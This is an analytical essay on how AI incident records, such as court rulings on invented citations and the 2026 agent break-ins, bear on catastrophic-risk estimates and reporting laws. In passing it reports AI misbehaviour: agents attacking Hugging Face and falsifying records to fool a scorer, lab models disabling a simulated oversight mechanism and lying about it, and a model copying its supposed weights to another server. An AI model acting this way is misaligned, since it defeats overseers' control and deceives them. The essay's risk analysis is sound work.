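To use made-up numbers, suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that developers will lose control of AI with catastrophic results. Suppose also that courts would be 95% likely to find many invented citations if this is true and 90% likely if it is false, since hurried people would be using imperfect tools either way. The ratio of those two likelihoods is about 1.056, so finding many invented citations would raise the person's estimate from 10% to about 10.5%. An observation with a ratio of 3 would raise it to 25%, or odds of 3 to 9.

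Courts have issued more than two thousand of these rulings, but multiplying the odds by 1.056 for each one would be a mistake, because ratios multiply in this way only if each observation adds new evidence. Once people know that chatbots invent cases and that busy users file them, the next ruling is about equally likely under every view, so its ratio is close to 1. Using 1.056 every time would wrongly take the same person past 50% after only 41 rulings.

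An event that is more likely under one view than the other can change a belief much more. One example would be a serious break-in, within two years, by agents at a company that had taken all the known precautions. Someone might put the chance of this at 60% if the claim about losing control is true and 20% if it is false, a ratio of 3. If the two years passed without such a break-in, the ratio would be 40% to 80%, or a half, and the 10% would fall to about 5%. Anyone who would count the break-in as evidence therefore has to count its absence too. It is harder to assign such probabilities to the break-ins of 2026, because the companies had left out basic precautions and the break-ins can be explained under either view.

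### Heinrich's triangle

The belief that small failures predict large ones comes largely from H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers often draw this as a triangle, and many took it to mean that preventing small accidents would prevent a proportionate number of deaths. If AI failures followed the same pattern, two thousand bad court filings would be alarming because they would imply that much more serious failures were likely too.

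Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, describes a search for the research behind the ratio that found only Heinrich's own books. Heinrich also changed his description of the accidents between editions, though he reported no new data. In the first edition, all 330 accidents had the same cause. In the second they were "of the same kind", and in the third they also involved the same person. Manuele imagines a builder who steps back into an unguarded opening on the tenth floor. Heinrich's ratio would give the builder a ten in eleven chance of escaping unhurt.

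Heinrich also counted as "major" any injury reported to an insurer or a state compensation official. Most of these were not even fractures, so the ratio did not measure how many small accidents precede a death.

A more important criticism is that small and large accidents often have different causes. In Manuele's experience, many serious injuries come from unusual combinations of failures that rarely appear in records of everyday accidents. He cites American insurance figures showing that, between 1999 and 2003, claims worth less than $2,000 fell about three times as much as claims worth $10,000 to $50,000, and about five times as much as those above $50,000.

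Larger studies disagree about how well small accidents predict deaths. *Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018), an American government study of more than 25,000 workplaces over 13 years, found that workplaces with more low-severity incidents had a higher chance of a death over time. But Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, found no discernible association between deaths and the rate of recordable injuries in 17 years of data covering trillions of hours of work. They concluded that recordable injuries occur almost entirely at random.

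Both findings could be right. A badly run workplace may have more accidents of every size, while most month-to-month change in an injury rate is noise. The government study did not test whether small and large accidents have similar causes, so it does not show that preventing small ones would save lives.

Manuele makes one exception that seems useful for AI. Frequent accidents can predict serious ones if they involve a source of high energy, such as electricity or heavy vehicles. For example, a forklift that just misses someone could have killed them. In an AI system, the nearest equivalent of energy is probably what the system has access to. A judge can reject a false statement in a brief, but a similar error by an agent controlling a power station could do damage before anyone reads it.

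### The warning BP missed

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers restarting a unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed into a drum that vented to the open air, and the vapour caught fire.

In January 2007, a panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker reported on BP's five American refineries. It found that BP had mistaken improving personal-injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety. Personal safety means preventing falls, cuts and vehicle accidents, while process safety means keeping dangerous materials inside the equipment. A company can reduce falls with handrails and training without repairing a faulty level gauge.

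Before the explosion at Texas City, BP had far better evidence of the danger than an injury rate could provide, even one based on hundreds of minor injuries. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, found eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004 involving the vent drum of the unit that later exploded. Two led to fires, and in the other six, flammable vapour gathered at or near ground level but did not ignite.

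A government that tracked catastrophic risk from AI by counting invented citations could repeat BP's mistake. If chatbots stopped inventing legal cases next year, lawyers would benefit, but AI agents might be just as likely as before to break into a stranger's computers.

### Measuring how close an event came

Safety engineers use the term "precursor" for a lesser event that contains some of the steps to a disaster. In September 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The operators worked out what was happening and stopped the leak. Eighteen months later, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there misread the situation, and part of the reactor core melted.

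In 1978 an expert committee urged the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to analyse precursors, and the NRC set up a programme to do so after the Three Mile Island accident. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), power plants have to report certain failures, and a national laboratory screens out about 85% of the reports. Analysts then enter most of the remaining events into a model of the plant where each occurred. The model lists the combinations of failures that would damage the core and the probability of each.

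If something like a power cut has started a dangerous sequence, the analysts calculate the probability that it would have ended in core damage. If a piece of equipment was merely out of order, they calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event usually counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, a precursor is "important" from one in 10,000 and "significant" from one in 1,000.

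This method can show that an event that ended harmlessly was extremely dangerous. In March 1978, a failed power supply at the Rancho Seco plant in California gave operators false readings, and they let a steam generator run dry. The core was not damaged, but the NRC estimates that the chance of damage was 30%.

A simple count of precursors can mislead. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 74 precursors over ten years, two of which account for about 65% of the total risk. Those two were, on average, about 67 times as dangerous as the other 72. Removing half of the 72 would have nearly halved the count but lowered the total risk by less than a fifth.

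In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. The plane hit a mountain ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had passed the warning on to TWA.

Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA removes names from the reports, and people who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports can't be used to measure how common a problem is, but airlines can learn from them about hazards that other airlines' crews escaped.

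An AI equivalent would need parts of both systems. Developers would have to report serious failures even when they happened in tests and hurt nobody, and employees who reported them would need protection. Investigators would need a defined disaster to measure against, as nuclear analysts use core damage, and a list of the steps and safeguards between an ordinary failure and that disaster. This approach can work outside nuclear power. The American government already publishes precursor data on offshore oil and gas equipment (Bureau of Transportation Statistics, *Precursor Safety Data Publications*).

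The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is an obvious event to analyse this way. *On the Loose* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, points out that the agents did not copy themselves out of OpenAI's computers. So they had taken some, but not all, of the steps to a lasting loss of control.

Suppose investigators judged that three safeguards had remained, each with a one in ten chance of failing. The chance of all three failing was one in 1,000 if they would fail independently, but one in ten if a single weakness would defeat them all. AI researchers have nothing comparable to the decades of data nuclear engineers have on how often valves and generators fail, separately and together. An agent looking for a way past a safeguard is also a different problem from a valve that wears out. The first estimates for AI would therefore be rough, but the list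 of safeguards would be useful even without probabilities.

The first screening would probably exclude an invented citation, because the chatbot gave a false answer to a person's question without acquiring any access or evading any control.

### Normal accidents

Precursor analysis works only for sequences that somebody has thought of. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some technologies the dangerous sequences are the ones nobody could have listed. His argument depends on two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators can't easily see. Tight coupling means that one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that there is little time to intervene.

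In a system with both properties, several minor faults can combine into an accident before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow called these accidents normal because they follow from the design, not because they are frequent. Extra alarms and backups may not help much, since they add parts that can interact. He concluded that society should redesign some technologies and abandon others, including nuclear power.

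The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) accepts Perrow's explanation of accidents but not his solution. It argues that society may reasonably decide that an accident would be less bad than rebuilding a technology from scratch, and that accidents teach people how to prevent worse ones. Its example is the Morris worm of 1988, a program that a Cornell graduate student released to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made it spread out of control, and within hours it disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network.

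The worm led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team, which began at Carnegie Mellon University with four part-time workers. An international network of such teams took until about 2005 to build. The commentary argues that accidents like the worm are valuable if investigators can understand them, and it calls for similar teams for AI agents before someone deliberately releases a swarm of agents. It also warns that there won't be two decades to build the teams this time.

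The Hugging Face attack only partly fits Perrow's theory. The agents' communication with one another is the sort of unplanned interaction he had in mind. But the coupling was not especially tight, because the attack went on long enough for someone watching to stop it. Perrow's theory is also about accidents that happen despite good management, and in this case basic precautions were missing.

The comparison with the Morris worm also depends on people surviving each accident well enough to learn from it. That was true in 1988 and in the Hugging Face attack, but people who fear a catastrophe doubt that it will be true of every future accident.

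### Whether moderate harms could add up

Small failures could matter even if none of them is a step towards a takeover. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts the usual picture, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative picture, many smaller harms gradually weaken the economy, political institutions and people's trust in one another. Each harm makes the others worse, and society becomes less able to recover from shocks. Eventually, an event that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

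Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, governments watch their citizens constantly, and fake material has made it hard to know what to believe. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets, and years of disinformation prevent governments and citizens from cooperating. Riots follow, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

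On this account, invented citations are themselves one of the harms that accumulate, because they make legal documents less trustworthy. The argument also gives people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction a reason to work on the same problems. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) adds that such harms are easy to overlook, since they can build up through repeated use without any single event that clearly breaks a rule. An incident database might therefore miss most of them.

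Kasirzadeh anticipates the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 showed how fast a crisis in one region can spread. But economies and supply chains largely recovered from the pandemic, so it is weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a collapse can last for generations and still be recoverable. Kasirzadeh explains how a severe collapse could happen but says much less about why it would be permanent.

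Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that the feedback in Kasirzadeh's scenario only ever makes things worse. Real societies, he argues, notice that they are in trouble, argue about it and organise, and some of what they do reduces the harm. He makes the same complaint about *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a related account in which people slowly lose influence over institutions that no longer need them. He still thinks the struggle over AI could itself cause abrupt and serious disruption.

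The court record contains some of the corrective feedback Jedlička has in mind. Opponents look up citations, judges punish lawyers, and Westlaw and Lexis put warnings on decisions that discuss invented cases. So far, these responses have not stopped people from filing fakes, but they have kept most known fakes from becoming law. Kasirzadeh's argument would gain support if these responses began to fail, for example if courts relied on invented cases more often and later courts cited those rulings, or if judges became too busy to check.

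She does not estimate how likely such a collapse is, and she calls for computer simulations to test and refine the idea. Until someone builds good ones, the accumulative argument is a reason to watch how harms interact, but nobody can use it to estimate how much two thousand court rulings raise the risk.

### What a clean record rules out

People also draw the opposite conclusion, that AI must be fairly safe because it has not yet caused a catastrophe. Statisticians use the rule of three to check how much reassurance such a record gives. If each of *n* independent trials has the same probability *p* of disaster, the chance of getting through all of them safely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is approximately 3/*n*, which is therefore the 95% upper limit on the risk per trial. The limit is about 3% after 100 trials without a disaster and about 0.3% after 1,000.

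OpenAI released ChatGPT 48 months ago, at the end of November 2022. If each month since then counts as a trial, the upper limit on the chance of catastrophe is about 6% a month, or more than 50% a year. Four years without a catastrophe therefore can't rule out even Christiano's estimate of about 10% for the next twelve months.

Counting conversations instead of months gives a far smaller risk per trial, but there are also far more trials to come. After a billion conversations without a catastrophe, the upper limit on the risk per conversation is three in a billion, which would still allow an average of three catastrophes in the next billion. Most conversations, like most of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts, also shouldn't count as trials.

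A worse problem with applying the rule to AI is that the system keeps changing. Suppose a company releases five versions of an agent, a few months apart, and each completes 10,000 tasks without a disaster. Pooling all 50,000 tasks gives an upper limit of 0.006%. But if the versions differ, only the latest 10,000 tasks are evidence about the latest version, and the limit rises to 0.03%. A sixth version would have no trials when it was released, so the rule would give no useful limit for it.

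Records from earlier versions are still informative if a new version is likely to behave similarly, but someone has to establish that. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions almost four times as often as Opus 4.7, so a long, clean record with Opus 4.7 would have been a poor guide to Mythos 5. Companies also give newer agents more access and longer tasks, so even an unchanged model may face new opportunities to do harm.

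By Bayes' rule, a quiet period should change most people's minds only a little. Suppose someone is evenly split between Christiano's estimate of a 10% risk of takeover in the coming year and the view that the risk is close to zero. A year without a takeover is 90% likely on the first view and almost certain on the second, so confidence in Christiano's estimate should fall from 50% to about 47%. Christiano also puts the risk at about 50% over three years of development at full speed. Three such years without a takeover should reduce confidence in that estimate from 50% to about 33%.

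A quiet period would be even weaker evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's view, because they predict disaster from systems much smarter than people and don't say when it will happen.

### How near misses make people complacent

Calculating risk from a clean record assumes that people can tell a safe outcome from a lucky one. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University have found that they often can't. In experiments they published in 2008, participants judged a fictional manager who had skipped a review and failed to investigate a possible design flaw before launching a spacecraft. Some participants read that the mission went smoothly, others that the flaw caused a problem but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in the right position, and a third group that the spacecraft was lost. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the one whose mission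 had no problem, and much higher than the one who lost the spacecraft, although all three had made the same decisions.

In another experiment, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on when a severe dust storm was almost certain. All of them knew that such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Those who had heard that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed felt safer, and about three-quarters of them drove on, compared with 13% of those who had no such information.

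Past survival can be evidence of safety when nobody knows the odds of failure. If a rover has come through many storms, its wheels may be stronger than engineers feared. Dillon and Tinsley told participants the probability, so past survival gave them no reason to revise it, which makes the experiment good evidence of complacency. The case of AI developers is more ambiguous because they don't know the odds, and they can more easily persuade themselves that a lucky escape shows their safeguards work.

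A near miss does not always have this effect. Tinsley and Dillon, in later work with Matthew Cronin, found that people became more cautious when a description made clear how nearly the disaster had happened, and less cautious when it emphasised that they had escaped. The wording of an incident report could affect what a company does next. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that OpenAI was lucky its agents had hit another AI company rather than ordinary people. A report explaining what the same agents could have done to a hospital would be more likely to change how companies run their tests than one recording only that Hugging Face recovered.

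## How incident records are used in law and policy

Legislators often have to set rules for AI before anyone can tell whether a system is safe or has only been lucky so far. The International AI Safety Report (2026), which an independent team wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to those risks.

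Waiting for more evidence makes sense only if that evidence could change the decision. Suppose a rule would cost 10 units and, if the danger is real, would prevent a harm costing 100. The rule is worth adopting if the chance of a real danger is above 10%. An official who puts that chance at 6% might reasonably wait. Another thousand rulings on invented citations would barely change the official's estimate, but a serious break-in at a careful company might triple the odds, raising the estimate to about 16%, which is above the threshold.

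### Recorded harms and laboratory tests

The International AI Safety Report, which makes no policy recommendations, relies on recorded events for some risks and on experiments for others. It cites real cases of executives sending millions to fraudsters who used fake voices or video. For reliability, it cites fabricated legal citations and medical misdiagnoses that have already done harm. Its evidence on cyberattacks includes AI companies' own accounts of criminals and state-linked groups using AI tools. For manipulation and biological weapons, it relies more on experiments and on tests of what models know.

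The evidence on loss of control comes almost entirely from laboratories. In one experiment, researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In another, a model copied files to a new server after being led to believe they were its own code and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour).

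The paper distinguishes loss of control over AI from the unwanted outputs of today's systems. Loss of control would require a system with far greater abilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. The paper discusses fabricated citations in a separate section on reliability and does not use them as evidence that people will lose control of AI.

The report's evidence ends before December 2025, so its judgement that current systems could not cause a loss of control is now a year old. The break-ins of summer 2026 were real incidents that add to the laboratory findings, although they also began in tests.

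### What developers must report

Reporting laws are partly a response to the evidence dilemma, because they can produce evidence before anyone has settled how dangerous AI is. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares how the main laws define the events that developers must report.

The EU's AI Act applies to a "serious incident", which means that an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

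- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

California's SB 53 covers frontier models, roughly the most capable ones, and applies to a "critical safety incident". This can be any of four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
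- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

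| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
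| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

Article 55 has applied since August 2025 and SB 53 since January 2026. The RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The EU scheduled Article 73 for August 2026, but the Commission later proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems.

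*Mata* would fall below all these thresholds. The invented cases wasted time and money but didn't injure anyone or destroy anything. In the EU, an invented citation might count as a serious incident if it led a judge to deny someone a fair hearing. Even then, Article 73 would apply only if the software was high-risk. That category includes tools meant to help judges research the law, but not tools for lawyers or litigants.

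California's definition may also exclude some much more worrying events. Nobody died or was injured when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the damage fell far short of a catastrophe. Under SB 53, the attack would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Some agents did falsify records to fool the automatic scorer, but lawyers could argue about whether a scorer is one of a developer's controls.

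Reports of incidents that meet the thresholds may never become public. *Whose Risks Count?* notes that the EU requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to authorities, but not to the public. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and plans to publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. Courts, by contrast, routinely publish rulings on invented citations.

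The public record can be badly distorted when mistakes and grave events become public at different rates. Suppose that 1,000 professional mistakes and 20 grave events happen in a year, and half of the mistakes but only a tenth of the grave events become public. Readers would see 500 mistakes and two grave events, a ratio of 250 to 1, when the true ratio was 50 to 1.

Deaths often become public anyway, because relatives sue and journalists investigate. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their agents' break-ins themselves. The distortion is probably worst for events that happen inside a company and hurt nobody, but some of those events would be the best evidence of whether developers can control their systems.

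### Incident records in argument

The International AI Safety Report includes a chart of the monthly number of events involving AI-generated content recorded in the OECD's monitor, which has risen greatly since 2021. The accompanying text mentions the rise but cautions that limited data on frequency and severity make it hard to assess how much AI adds to the risk. A policymaker who saw only the chart could easily miss that caveat.

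The same chapter has better evidence of how common one of these harms is. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2%, or about 350 people, said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. Because the researchers know how many people they asked, they could repeat the survey to find out whether the problem was growing, which they couldn't establish from news reports alone.

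Other writers use incident records to make a more reassuring case. Trout and colleagues, for example, conclude that AI use is growing much faster than incidents. That conclusion would be a poor reason for a government to postpone regulation, because the incident lists could not have kept up with the growth in use.

Both sides of the debate over AI risk have used the break-ins of 2026 as evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology cited them as a warning sign, while Kapoor and Narayanan blamed missing precautions. The record supports both claims, but it can't show that those precautions would be enough against more capable agents, because none of the companies had all of them in place.

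### Looking for harm to workers

Governments might also use the databases to choose which problems to address. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) tested whether two of the databases could help officials protect American workers.

In August 2024, Ledford searched the OECD's monitor for American incidents since January 2023 that its software had tagged as affecting workers. The search returned 600 incidents, based on 6,744 news reports. The monitor had marked 35% of these incidents as future threats, compared with 25% of all its incidents. In arts, entertainment and recreation, the share was 70%.

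The AI Incident Database had no filter for workers, so Ledford downloaded all 721 incidents and searched the articles for terms such as "hiring", "workplace" and "worker death". More than 120 incidents matched, and Ledford read their articles and kept the 57 in which AI had already harmed workers or put them at risk at work.

All six incidents that matched the search term "scheduling" concerned labour, but only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation" did. Many of the other 22 were about matters such as payments to consumers. Searching only for "scheduling" would have avoided these false matches but missed 51 of the 57 relevant incidents.

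The 600 and the 57 can't be compared as measures of harm. The OECD's figure includes predictions, and its "workers" category covers engineers who build AI as well as people whose jobs AI changes. Ledford's figure excludes predictions but depends on one researcher's judgement about what counts as a labour issue.

Ledford concluded that the trackers were not detailed or reliable enough to support comprehensive policy on protecting workers. This is in large part because they depend on news reports. Hollywood strikes over AI received heavy coverage, so an official who ranked industries by number of reports might put actors ahead of warehouse workers without learning who faced more danger. The trackers may have improved since 2024, but better labels would not correct uneven press coverage.

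### Comparing incidents with company filings

*Whose Risks Count?* examines whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI later causes. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They used Anthropic's Claude models to sort both into 24 types of risk, and the results agreed closely with a human coder's on samples of about 100.

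For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after the event.

| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Before Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, Alphabet had warned about that type of risk. It had not disclosed the type of risk involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

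Companies disclosed the relevant risk in advance for 67% of system failures, a group that includes false information, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. To check whether this gap could arise simply because some companies list more risks than others, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year 1,000 times. On average, the shuffles put 29% of the harms to society among the risks disclosed in advance, compared with 1% in the real data.

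Companies now disclose more, and the share of incidents whose risk type they never mentioned fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But this measure would count a general warning that AI may produce false information as disclosure of an invented court case. For 845 incidents, companies had warned of the risk beforehand and continued to do so afterward. In 746 of these cases, they left the relevant passage unchanged or made edits that added nothing about the risk. Companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents. Earlier research on cybersecurity is another reason for caution. After the SEC issued guidance in 2011, companies disclosed cyber risks whether or not they were especially exposed, and the disclosures became less closely associated with later breaches.

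The researchers use these results to argue that companies should also have to disclose harms to other people that don't threaten profits, or that regulators should make such harms expensive. The study is good evidence that investor filings leave out many harms to the public, but weaker evidence that disclosure would reduce those harms. Injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include safety records in their filings. But the study's AI examples, such as Cruise's recall of the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident, followed pressure from regulators, courts or the press. The data also exclude most private companies, and 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents involved no company registered with the SEC.

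### Making the records more informative

Usage data would be the most useful addition, because rates can't be calculated from counts alone. For agents, developers could publish the number of runs in which a model had real internet access or permission to delete files. They would probably object that such figures help competitors. Simple totals need not reveal anything about individual users, but counting sensitive conversations requires companies to analyse private logs. Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes recover personal information even from anonymised data.

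*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines incident reporting in nine American industries and recommends that governments and industry consider collecting reports of near misses as well as harms. It cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, and an estimate that near misses can be 300 times as common as harmful events. That estimate resembles Heinrich's triangle and deserves the same suspicion. A better reason to collect near misses is that investigators can learn from them which safeguard worked and how close it came to failing.

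A rule that covered every near miss would be unmanageable, because someone would have to submit a report each time a lawyer caught an invented case before filing. Regulators could instead require reports only for events such as an agent leaving its test environment or using credentials without permission, whether or not anyone was hurt. They would need to define these events precisely. When the American road safety regulator was unclear about which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, one manufacturer denied that a problem affected safety and later recalled vehicles for it.

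Voluntary reporting would avoid some of these disputes, but companies may not take part. NASA's confidential system for aviation has collected more than two million reports. A similar system for American railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would cooperate as readily as airlines, because the developers compete fiercely and already withhold technical information. AI companies also have almost no labour unions, which help run some of the aviation programmes.

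Fear of punishment also discourages reporting. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. But a system that promises to keep reports from courts is badly suited to holding anyone responsible. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that governments may need separate systems for learning from incidents and for accountability.

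Mandatory reporting can work where voluntary reporting doesn't. One study found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, even when the thief also took the key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

Root-cause analysis would make each report more useful. Sidhu and colleagues describe a method for investigating agent incidents by examining the system's training, its instructions and tools, and its errors in interpreting the task. For an invented citation, an investigator would want to know which model produced it, whether the model could search a legal database, what the user asked and who checked the answer. Courts usually have no reason to establish all this, which is why many of Charlotin's entries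 don't identify the tool.

Such investigations take time and depend on detailed logs. Sidhu and colleagues propose letting companies file a short initial report, mark what they don't yet know, and add causes later. But a company that expects a lawsuit may keep fewer records, so the law would have to specify which logs to preserve. Automatic monitoring would not be enough. In one study of cloud services for generative AI, people rather than software reported 38.3% of the incidents.

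More reporting rules could also add paperwork without improving the evidence. In the United States, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, some of which duplicate one another. Wei and Heim did not do a full cost-benefit analysis, and they acknowledge that other policies might achieve the same goals better.

Publishing incident reports would correct some of the public record's bias towards small mistakes, but full reports could expose trade secrets or help attackers. Wei and Heim point out that disclosing a safety hazard helps others avoid it, while disclosing a security weakness may help someone exploit it. The 2026 break-ins involved both. A regulator could publish what the agents did and which precautions were missing, but withhold the technical details of the weakness until the affected companies had fixed it.
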